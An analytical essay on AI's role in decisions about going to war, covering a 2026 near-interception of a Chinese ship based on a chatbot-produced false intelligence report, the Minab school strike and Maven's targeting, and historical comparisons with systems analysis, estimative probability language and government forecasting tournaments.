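Scholars of military AI have mostly studied weapons and targeting. Erskine and Miller, who work on international relations, argue for paying more attention to the earlier decision about whether to fight. They think AI could affect that decision in two ways. Automated defences could start a conflict by themselves, for example by retaliating against a cyber attack or when underwater drones from two navies interact badly. Leaders could also consult decision-support systems before deciding whether to fight.

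Erskine and Miller consider it "imminent and inevitable" that decision-support systems will be used directly in decisions about going to war. Leaders making these decisions have to assess threats, predict what an adversary will do and compare the consequences of acting and waiting, and machine-learning systems are built to make predictions of this kind. People already use such systems in courts, hospitals and aircraft, and governments fear falling behind their rivals.

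Those reasons make direct use likely, but not "inevitable". Usefulness and rivalry explain why a defence ministry would buy a forecasting system, but a president could still ignore its forecasts. There is also little public evidence that such systems can anticipate wars. Fortune's *US intelligence agencies using generative AI* (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power, working for a US government client, predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty. That was a harder test than Grok's question about Venezuela, but one success again proves little unless we can see the firm's other forecasts, including any of wars that never happened.

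Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders will mistake fluent answers for careful judgement, defer to them, and then feel less responsible for the result. They base this partly on the view that language models only imitate reasoning, which many AI researchers would dispute. The worry holds either way, since people can defer too much even to an advisor that reasons well.

Their strongest point is that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war, because it is used to collect and analyze intelligence. An analyst who uses a chatbot can bring AI into a leader's decision even if the leader hasn't adopted it.

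### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept it. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

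The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's findings, the analyst in effect asked a chatbot what the ship was carrying, giving it intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, although its use of classified intercepts suggests a government system.

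The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. The officers who received it were used to trusting documents of that kind.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when, just before the operation was due to begin, officials went back to the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it and called off the boarding. The public accounts don't name these officials or explain why they checked. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pacific branch nor the Pentagon responded to its questions.

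Intelligence agencies can make this mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and inspectors who searched it found none. The chatbot probably made the mistake easier to commit, because one person could collect the evidence, interpret it and produce a report without needing a colleague to agree.

The check worked, but it came at the last possible moment, and officials may have made it only because boarding a Chinese ship is obviously dangerous. They might never check a false report about a less provocative matter, such as which of two militias controls a road.

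### Depending on AI without knowing it

Aircraft took off because of a chatbot's answer, although the commanders who prepared to board the ship had not chosen to consult an AI advisor. If a researcher had asked them that morning whether they relied on AI for decisions about China, they could honestly have said no.

Senior officers can rarely check raw intelligence, so they judge a report by who sent it, how similar reports have turned out and whether it looks professional. These were reasonable guides when a polished report took an analyst hours to write, since someone who spent that long on the evidence had a fair chance of noticing a problem. AI can now polish a report in seconds and remove signs of doubt, such as a hesitant phrase or a gap in the argument, that might have prompted a commander to question it.

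Suppose that a commander's staff reports have been right 95% of the time. Analysts then begin to base one report in five on chatbot answers that they don't check, and those reports are right only 70% of the time. The overall share of wrong reports becomes:

(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 10%

The error rate has doubled, and the unchecked fifth of the reports now causes 60% of the errors. But the staff is still right nine times out of ten, so the commander will probably go on trusting every report equally. That trust is a little too high on average and much too high for the reports that rely on the chatbot. If the commander doesn't know which ones those are, the good reports will keep giving the commander reason to trust the bad ones. Two reports can also seem to confirm each other when both analysts asked the same model.

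Hidden dependence can be beneficial. If analysts use AI to search more documents and then check what it finds, the commander gets better reports without knowing why. The harm comes when analysts stop checking. Nicholas Clark, a retired colonel who had served as an intelligence officer with special operations units, wrote a commentary on military AI titled *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025). The following year, an analyst in the same part of the military sent out the report on the ship.

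### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day Maven suggested its 1,000 targets, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. A letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths. American officials have preliminarily accepted responsibility and blamed outdated intelligence, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

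EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation into AI's role in the strike. Sources who had taken part in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and that Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

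The original mistake was a human one, made years earlier. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

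So the AI seems to have passed on an old error rather than introduced a new one, and a purely human staff working from the same database could have chosen the same target. The argument for blaming the software rests on speed. Spending 15 minutes checking recent images of each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours of work. A staff of 2,000 could finish in under ten minutes, but a staff of 20 would need more than twelve hours. These staff sizes are only illustrative, because nobody has published the size of Central Command's targeting staff that day. On the first day of a war, a commander with a small staff and a long list of targets will struggle to have each one checked carefully.

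It is unclear whether anyone made such checks. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder notes that nobody has established whether Central Command did it. Blame depends heavily on the answer. If vetters looked at recent images and approved the target anyway, the human safeguard failed, and slower software wouldn't have helped much. If the command skipped vetting because it trusted Maven's list, that would be a grave case of over-trusting a machine. It would be automation bias in the strict sense only if staff had evidence in front of them that the site was a school, but the 2019 note apparently never reached them.

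David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how much the person relied on the recommendation, since someone who approves a list at one target a minute also makes the final decision. The Pentagon's inquiry could settle this. It was reportedly finished by the end of May, but the department had not published it by late October, and Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

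### What changed afterwards

American military use of AI doesn't appear to have fallen after either failure, though figures for classified systems are secret, so an unreported decline is possible. After the Los Angeles Times published its findings on the school, the Pentagon announced an initiative for AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In September 2026 the department was moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and was also deploying models tuned for military use.

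The public remarks of Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, show how caution about AI and reliance on it can go together. In May, AP's report on wary senior officers, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), named him. In August, months after one of the command's analysts had sent out the false report on the ship, Bradley said that AI-enabled intelligence was allowing missions that would once have been impossible (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). He may have been right about those missions. A commander who has seen a tool succeed many times can reasonably keep using it after a failure if the failure leads to better checks.

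There is little public evidence of better checks. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Pentagon has principles for responsible AI, but the office in charge of them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*).

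Most of the pressure for new rules has come from Congress. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to examine both failures (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting on the commercial models that the military uses, but its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Neither the senators' request nor the proposed bill obliges an analyst to tell a commander that a chatbot identified the cargo.

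An error can only reduce the trust of people who hear about it. The false report circulated in the spring, and the public learned of it in September. Until then, thousands of officers and analysts who used similar tools probably did not know that one such tool had nearly caused a clash with China, and they kept judging the tools by the answers they happened to see.

Commanders may also keep relying on software they have come to doubt, because they no longer have enough people to do the work without it. Shanahan, Maven's first leader, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. A command that wanted to go back to checking every target by hand would first have to recruit and train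 staff, which could take years.

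## How long did systems analysis take to reach the top of government, and why did it recede?

Long before AI, American leaders had to decide how far to trust another new source of strategic advice, systems analysis. In the early 1950s a few economists and mathematicians began advising Air Force generals on where to base their bombers, and by 1961 some of them were working for the secretary of defence. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the rest of the government to adopt their methods. The government dropped that requirement in 1971.

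### Comparing whole ways of doing a job

The advisors called their method systems analysis. Alain Enthoven (1968), an economist who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, explained it in an interview for Johnson's presidential library. An analyst states the objective and chooses a way to measure success. The analyst then lists ways to reach the objective, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and looks for the one that achieves the most for the money. "Systems" means the comparison covers everything the job needs. Someone asking how many B-52 bombers to buy also has to consider the airfields, warning radars, pilots and supplies.

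An analyst's answer can change as they look at more of the system. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, they compared bombers at overseas bases with the same bombers in the United States. They noted that the overseas force might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period.

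Suppose that the same money buys 100 bombers in either place, and that in a month they can fly 250 strikes from overseas or 100 from home. The overseas bases look much better, but they are also closer to Soviet bombers. If a surprise attack would spare only 20% of the overseas force and 70% of the force at home, the order reverses. (The survival rates are invented.)

| | Overseas bases | Bases in the United States |
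|---|---|---|
| Strikes in a month with no surprise attack | 250 | 100 |
| Bombers that survive a surprise attack | 20% | 70% |
| Strikes in a month after the attack | 50 | 70 |

The overseas bases are the better choice only if more than 28% of their bombers survive, since 28% of 250 is 70. Nobody can know the survival rate in advance, so Enthoven's office would typically repeat such a calculation with a low, a most likely and a high value. At survival rates of 10%, 20% and 50%, the overseas force could fly 25, 50 or 125 strikes, against 70 from home. Because the better choice depends on the survival rate, a defence secretary should think hard about that assumption, or pay for some insurance against getting it wrong. If the same bases had come out ahead at all three rates, the secretary could have moved on to other questions.

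Enthoven used this approach in a dispute over whether to defend American cities against Soviet missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, told him and the secretary of the army to agree on their calculations or write down exactly where they differed. The important disagreement was over whether the Soviet Union would respond by adding warheads and decoys, and most of the dozens of others turned out to matter very little. The Army's studies had taken their figures for Soviet forces from intelligence estimates, which were based on the assumption that the United States would have no missile defence, and the Army had never mentioned this.

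Enthoven could calculate what would happen if the Soviets responded, but he left it to McNamara to judge whether they would, because he didn't think anyone could put a meaningful probability on it. Forecasting tournaments later challenged that view.

### From submarines to bomber bases

Systems analysis grew out of operational research, in which scientists study how armed forces use the equipment they already have. Britain developed operational research just before and during the Second World War. In 1941 scientists at the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command noticed that aircrews set their depth charges to explode about 100 feet down, although the submarines they were most likely to hit were still close to the surface. The crews set the charges shallower and sank more submarines. Officers could therefore check the scientists' advice against results fairly quickly.

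According to RAND (1996), its founders wanted to keep this kind of civilian scientific thinking available to the Air Force after the war. But RAND's analysts took on questions about forces that didn't exist yet, in wars that might never happen. Officers couldn't check the advice against results, so they had to judge it by its reasoning. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) quotes Clark Murdock's book on defence policy, which explained that systems analysts mostly explored different assumptions instead of calculating the best answer to a fixed problem. Their mathematics was also simpler than that of operational research.

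RAND's most famous study began when Harold Maddux, an Air Force colonel, asked how best to base the country's nuclear bombers. Albert Wohlstetter (1986) recalled in an interview that it looked like a dull logistics problem, and that he accepted it only after thinking about it for a weekend. He had joined RAND in February 1951 and had never analysed strategy before. The main bomber, the B-47, could reach targets about 2,100 nautical miles away, but its targets were between 3,100 and 6,200 miles from American bases.

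Official planners expected the Soviets to send a huge force straight over the North Pole, which would give the Americans about five hours' warning. Wohlstetter widened the question by asking how the Soviets would attack if they wanted to catch the bombers on the ground, and concluded that they would go around the radars. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered how the distances from each base to its targets, its supplies and the enemy affected both costs and losses. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only briefly, to refuel.

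The team worked from May 1951 to 1953 and gave about ninety briefings to Air Force staffs and commands. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) records that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, had the work sped up in 1952, and that an Air Staff committee finished its own analysis of the study on 1 September 1953. Wohlstetter had expected no effect before 1955 or 1956, but the Air Force changed its operations sooner. The advice took between two and five years to get from the colonel's question to changed practice, and two of those years were spent on the research.

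The bases study was already going out of date by then. In February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) reported in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences they had recommended for the 1950s would be useless against ballistic missiles, which the Soviets might have by the end of the decade. They had first looked at the problem four or five months earlier, within weeks of the Air Staff committee's report. The bases study was still worth adopting because the bombers needed protection in the meantime, but its advice would have been nearly worthless if the Air Force had taken until 1960 to accept it.

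### The same analyst, with and without a patron

Wohlstetter's next study is almost a natural experiment in what gets advice accepted. He and his colleagues recommended about fifty measures to help the bombers survive a nuclear attack, at a cost of about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. The study went through the Air Force much faster than his previous one. By then Wohlstetter had a record of persuading officers, although no war had tested his advice.

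The study then stalled. The Air Force could move its own bombers, but the new measures also needed action from the secretary of defence and the National Security Council, where Wohlstetter had no sponsor. He got another chance in 1957, when Rowan Gaither, who chaired RAND's board, led a presidential panel on civil defence and put the survival of the bombers on its agenda.

Enthoven, who was then at RAND, was frustrated that good studies on important problems were being filed away. On the advice of Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, he took a year's leave in 1960 to see the Pentagon from the inside. After John F. Kennedy won the presidential election that November, McNamara became defence secretary and made Hitch his comptroller, in charge of the budget. Hitch immediately asked Enthoven to join him.

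Wohlstetter noticed the difference at once. Early in the new administration, McNamara appointed him as his representative on a committee reviewing policy in Europe. Wohlstetter told McNamara that he would do what he thought sensible and report to him daily, and he met almost no resistance to ideas he would once have had to prove at length. His reputation had grown, which explains part of the difference, but it seems unlikely that reputation alone would have made a daily report enough where ninety briefings had once been needed.

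### Taking control of the budget

Hitch and Enthoven took over a budget that left out most of what a secretary of defense needed to know. It listed spending on personnel, equipment and research, but didn't show how much went to missions such as nuclear retaliation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed services, recommended forces without giving their cost, and the comptroller's office recommended budgets without saying which forces they would buy. In 1961 the Navy presented a calculation of how many missile submarines the country needed that never mentioned the Air Force, which controlled most of the strategic nuclear weapons.

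The new Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS) grouped all spending by military purpose and projected it several years ahead. According to Brookings (2021), officials started with a defence plan, identified different ways to meet it, and used analysis to find the cheapest. Smith (1965), in *Planning, Programming and Budgeting*, dates the system's first test to the defence budget for fiscal 1963, which Kennedy sent to Congress in January 1962.

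President Johnson was impressed by the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), and in August 1965 he told Cabinet members and agency heads to introduce it throughout the government (Johnson, 1965, *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*). Held (1966), in *PPBS comes to Washington*, reports that all departments and most agencies first used it in May 1966.

| Step | From | To | Lag |
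|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime operational research to an independent RAND | 1941 | 1948 | 7 years |
| Independent RAND to its analysts holding senior Pentagon posts | 1948 | 1961 | 13 years |
| Start of the bases study to the Air Staff's report on it | May 1951 | September 1953 | 2 years 4 months |
| McNamara's arrival to the first budget under PPBS | January 1961 | January 1962 | 1 year |
| McNamara's arrival to Enthoven's promotion to assistant secretary | January 1961 | July 1965 | 4½ years |
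| Johnson's order to the first civilian plans | August 1965 | May 1966 | 9 months |
| Johnson's order to the end of the civilian requirement | August 1965 | June 1971 | 5 years 10 months |

Systems analysis therefore took about ten years to reach the top of the Pentagon, counting from the start of the bases study, or thirteen from RAND's independence. The delay ended largely because of McNamara's appointment, but he might not have been able to do the same in 1951. Enthoven said that his office had relied on at least ten years of research at RAND and elsewhere, so analysts spent part of the delay doing the work that made systems analysis worth adopting.

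The nine-month figure for the civilian agencies is the least impressive in the table because it measures how quickly they filled in the forms, and an agency can send the Budget Bureau a long-range plan in May without having changed any of its decisions.

### Why McNamara's support mattered so much

Enthoven said that if the armed services had thought systems analysis was only his and Hitch's idea, they would have gone straight to McNamara. Because McNamara wanted the analysis himself, a general who disliked a calculation had to argue against it.

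McNamara also insisted on seeing every study the department produced. Enthoven had advised him against this in 1961, fearing that the services would press their analysts to bias any study they knew the secretary would read. McNamara replied that it was Enthoven's job to keep the studies unbiased. Sharing the studies also let each service look for hidden assumptions in the others' work. Enthoven later said his advice had been mistaken.

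The budget gave the analysts influence that advice alone rarely has. Each service needed money every year, so it had to respond to the office that checked its requests. The 18th Airborne Corps's exercises helped Maven in a similar way. The corps's commander, Kurilla, was also a patron, but on a much smaller scale than McNamara, who controlled spending for all the services.

A strong patron can also make advice look better than it is. Officials may praise an analysis because the secretary likes it, and the secretary then hears that everyone finds it useful. RAND seems to have recognised that decision-makers needed to know how analysis could mislead them. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, ed., 1964) collects lectures from a RAND course designed mainly for decision-makers, which covered the weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis as well as its uses.

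### What officers and civilian agencies had against it

Many officers thought the analysts should not be telling them how to fight. Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara's top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020) complains that about 200 analysts with little or no military experience came to plan the entire force. The analysts were young, and American Heritage attributes some of the hostility towards them to their occasional lack of tact.

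The objection had merit, because an officer who has maintained aircraft in the desert knows things that cost tables never include, and a model that leaves them out will be wrong. Enthoven told a Senate committee that big mistakes about the cost of new weapons had become much less likely. Within a year, many weapons were costing far more than his office had projected, because its methods had left out changes in technology and economic conditions.

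But the services were also defending their bargaining power. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, when the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before. A secretary without his own analysts could cut such a request only by haggling. Analysts let him ask why the Air Force, Navy, Marines and Army each needed more aircraft for much the same job, a question no service was likely to welcome, however good the analysis.

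Outsiders find it very hard to tell an officer's professional judgement from self-interest, because an officer protecting a budget will sincerely believe that the country needs the aircraft it pays for. The only practical remedy is to test the particular objection. If an officer says that a calculation ignores sandstorms, someone can add them and see whether the answer changes.

Most civilian agencies couldn't do systems analysis. They had few trained analysts, no equivalent of RAND to draw on, and often no data on what their programmes achieved. Their goals were also harder to measure. An analyst can estimate how many bombers would survive an attack, but comparing a year of job training with a new clinic is much less straightforward. Enthoven thought the method would suit many civilian agencies, but warned that nobody could extend it "by fiat". Each agency would need able people, a head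 who wanted the analysis, and years of research on its own problems.

Johnson's order gave the agencies months to comply. They produced a lot of paperwork, which budget officials and Congress mostly ignored, and in June 1971 the Nixon administration stopped asking for it.

The Pentagon's budgeting system outlasted its analysts' influence. Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary in 1969, kept the system but let the services make the first proposals, leaving the analysts to review them. The Joint DOD/GAO Working Group's *The DOD Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System* (1983) found the system still in use, and the department was running a renamed version decades later. An institution can therefore keep using a tool long after its leaders have stopped giving the advice much weight.

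### Who chooses the objective?

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who studied budgets, doubted that analysts could stay as neutral as they claimed. He distinguished two kinds of efficiency in *PPBS* (1967). A technician pursuing "pure efficiency" finds the cheapest way to meet an objective set by someone else. An analyst pursuing "mixed efficiency" who finds that the objective costs too much changes it to suit the resources available.

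Enthoven's work on oil imports shows how his approach differed from a technician's. Coal producers and railways wanted tighter limits on imported fuel oil, which would increase demand for coal and create jobs in Appalachia, a poor mining region. A technician would have worked out the cheapest way to limit the imports, but Enthoven and Hitch calculated that each new job would cost electricity users in the north-east at least $12,000 a year, and probably several times that. They concluded that there had to be better ways to help Appalachia, and the government didn't adopt the proposal.

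That result seems sensible if the limits were purely a way to create jobs, which is how the analysts had treated them. But a senator from a coal state might have cared about keeping particular towns alive or honouring a promise. Wildavsky worried that analysts would leave out such aims because they were political or hard to price, and that the people who had bargained for them would lose influence to officials at the centre. By 1969 he was also arguing that civilian agencies did not know how to do programme budgeting, and that the attempt was giving policy analysis a bad name.

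Enthoven and his former Pentagon colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the method in *How much is enough?* (1971). They argued that a defence secretary needs analysts who don't belong to any service, because otherwise all the advice comes from people with a stake in the answer. They also wanted analysts to state their objectives and assumptions openly, so that anyone who disagreed could point to the exact step they disputed and show what difference it made. They could fairly add that bargaining between the services has no such step, and that nobody in it need represent the public.

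They were right that hidden assumptions are worse than open ones, as the Army's missile defence studies showed. But Wildavsky was right that even an open assumption can settle a political question without a vote. His criticism applies most strongly to Wohlstetter's study, the work that made systems analysis famous. Colonel Maddux had asked which bases were best, and Wohlstetter instead studied how to survive a surprise attack. The Air Force was lucky that he did, and it had ninety chances to object. A coal miner in Appalachia had no chance to object to the assumptions in an analysis that affected him.

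### Vietnam

McNamara's analysts had much less to do with the fighting in Vietnam than their critics suggest. These critics often blame systems analysis for America's failure there because McNamara both promoted the method and ran the war. Enthoven said that his work was about future forces, so that he lived "several years in the future". As late as December 1968, he complained that analysis played little or no part in military operations, though he was also defending his own record.

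The analysts also took part in the war effort. About once a month, Enthoven flew to Hawaii to help review the production of bombs for Vietnam and make sure the forces didn't run short. This work was pure efficiency in Wildavsky's sense. It could make the supply of bombs cheaper and more reliable, but it didn't address whether bombing would work.

In May 1967 Enthoven did address the larger question, advising McNamara against sending the around 200,000 more troops that American commanders wanted. The commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. Enthoven calculated that even on the most optimistic assumptions, the extra troops would take about ten years to wipe out the enemy's forces. He also pointed out that the enemy could limit its losses by choosing when to fight.

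Commanders still measured progress by counting enemy dead. McNamara had asked for numbers on the war, and his staff supplied the ones they could collect. The body count was attractive because it came in every week and usually went up. But officers knew their superiors wanted high counts, so they had a reason to exaggerate or to include dead civilians. McNamara couldn't tell from even an honest count how long North Vietnam was willing to go on fighting, or whether villagers supported the government in Saigon.

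When his interviewer asked whether systems analysis had ever led the Pentagon astray, Enthoven answered that the main disappointments had come from too little analysis. He may have been right about Vietnam, where a serious test of the theory of wearing down the enemy might have exposed its weakness in 1965. But experts in almost any method can say this after a failure, and his answer would be more convincing if he had also said what result would count against the method.

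### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI advisors threaten the influence of established experts much as the analysts did. A foreign minister considering a ban on machine tool exports once had to rely on the ministry's sanctions department to estimate the risks. The minister can now ask a chatbot what the department left out, which takes away some of the department's power to steer the decision. Its staff will probably object that the model doesn't understand the rival government. Like the officers of the 1960s, they may well be right and also be protecting their position.

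AI advice is cheaper and faster to adopt than systems analysis was. McNamara had to create posts, recruit specialists and rebuild a budget, and his analysts drew on a decade of research. A minister can consult a chatbot immediately, without a new office or anyone's permission, at least on questions that aren't secret. That removes much of what slowed systems analysis, so the ten years it took to reach the top of government are a poor guide to how soon leaders will start asking AI for advice.

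Enthoven's office could also demand the Army's calculations and make the Army redo them with a Soviet response included. A chatbot might suggest the same test, but someone with authority would still have to order it. Ministers' private use of AI may therefore spread within months, while changing how a ministry prepares its advice still needs a powerful backer.

The ease of asking also means that fewer people check the advice. Wohlstetter's ninety briefings were slow, but they put his study in front of officers who knew the bombers and had strong reasons to look for mistakes. A minister who reads a chatbot's answer alone at night gets advice much sooner, but nobody from the embassy is there to object to it.

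## Why did accurate forecasts and decision aids often go unused?

Systems analysis reached the top of the Pentagon because a defence secretary wanted it, although nobody could check most of its advice against results. Psychologists, doctors and intelligence officials had better evidence for the forecasts and decision aids they built, which matched or beat experienced professionals in tests. Most of the professionals still did not use them.

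### Sherman Kent's odds

For much of the 1950s and 1960s, the historian Sherman Kent led the CIA office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates, which give American leaders the agreed view of all the intelligence agencies. In March 1951, one of these estimates warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the same question of the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

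Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the problem. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. They wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it.

Some colleagues pinned the table to their walls. Others laughed at it or never bothered to find out what it was for. The most serious opponents, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that it gave a false precision to guesses about the Kremlin. They also pointed out, and Kent admitted, that many readers would ignore the definitions however carefully an analyst followed them. Nor could a junior drafter tell the director of the CIA that the phrase he had just written broke the rules. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary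 and settled for nagging people.

The poets had a point about precision, since nobody could distinguish a 65% chance of invasion from a 70% one. But the phrase "serious possibility" hid a disagreement among the estimate's authors about whether an attack was likely. Kent also suspected that analysts chose such phrases partly to avoid responsibility. Whether or not Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, the authors could have said that the phrase covered the outcome.

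The agencies eventually adopted agreed lists of words for probability. According to *Review War and Chance*, in the CIA's journal, these lists multiplied after common standards arrived in 2007, and estimates now routinely include one. The standards came 56 years after the Yugoslav estimate, although the change required almost no resources. The lists make forecasts easier to check, but checking is still not easy because each word stands for a range of probabilities.

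### A market that closed before it opened

A prediction market produces probability estimates without requiring people to agree on them. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 if a government falls might trade at 60 cents, which means the traders together put the chance at about 60%.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on prediction markets in 2001 because they had done well at forecasting elections and printer sales. Hanson, one of the designers of the Policy Analysis Market, describes the project in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast political instability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries every quarter. They could also have traded on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and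 the price of oil. A minister planning a ban on machine tool exports needs this kind of forecast, both for what will happen if the ban goes ahead and for what will happen if it doesn't.

In one early simulation, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. With a new trading mechanism, groups of six people later set 255 prices in five minutes. The team planned to open the market to the public in January 2004.

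On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, called a press conference about the project's website. A sample screen on the site showed contracts on whether someone would assassinate the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and whether the king of Jordan would lose his throne. Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid" and asked how the king would feel about it (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). Wyden argued that terrorists could bet on their own attacks to make money, or to mislead the authorities. Newspapers joined the criticism the next morning, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme that day (Meirowitz and Tucker, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, 2004). According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offending contracts.

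The fear about profits was weak, because the team had limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. The worry about misleading the authorities was more reasonable, and the designers had been running experiments on manipulation from the start. Dorgan's remark about the king was harder to answer. Jordan was an ally, and an official American wager on its king's overthrow would have been just as insulting even if every forecast had been accurate.

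Wyden also called the evidence for such markets sketchy. That was fair for the Middle East, because this market had never made a public forecast. The affair shows that embarrassment can get a tool cancelled before anyone finds out whether it is accurate, but it can't show that officials rejected an accurate one. The market also had the disadvantage of belonging to the same Pentagon office as Total Information Awareness, a surveillance project that Wyden had been fighting for months.

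### The tournament that the agencies paid for

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, took a more cautious approach. From 2011 to 2015 it ran four forecasting tournaments among five teams of researchers, who recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers answered about 100 questions a year. One, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, was who would become president of Russia in 2012. Every day, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator.

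The evaluator used the Brier score, which penalized confident mistakes heavily because it squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. A team that gave an event an 80% chance scored (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happened and 0.8² = 0.64 if it didn't. The team with the lowest average score won.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first two years the project's best method beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. It attributes gains of about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them and letting them work together, and the largest gain, about 35%, to a better way of combining the forecasts.

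The method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government account of the project, gives the example of an average of 70% becoming 90%. This adjustment makes sense because if ten people each know a different fact that makes an event likely, someone who knew all ten facts would be more confident than any of them.

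By the end, the winning team beat the simple average of ordinary volunteers' forecasts by more than 70%, above IARPA's target of 50%. We can't tell from this whether the team would also have beaten intelligence analysts with access to secrets.

### Who wanted the forecasts?

The intelligence agencies also had their own prediction market, which opened in 2010 on a classified network. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it, using points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 41 high-quality intelligence reports. They drew 99 forecasts from the reports, posted them on the market as questions, and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability they implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer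 to the truth than those inferred from the reports.

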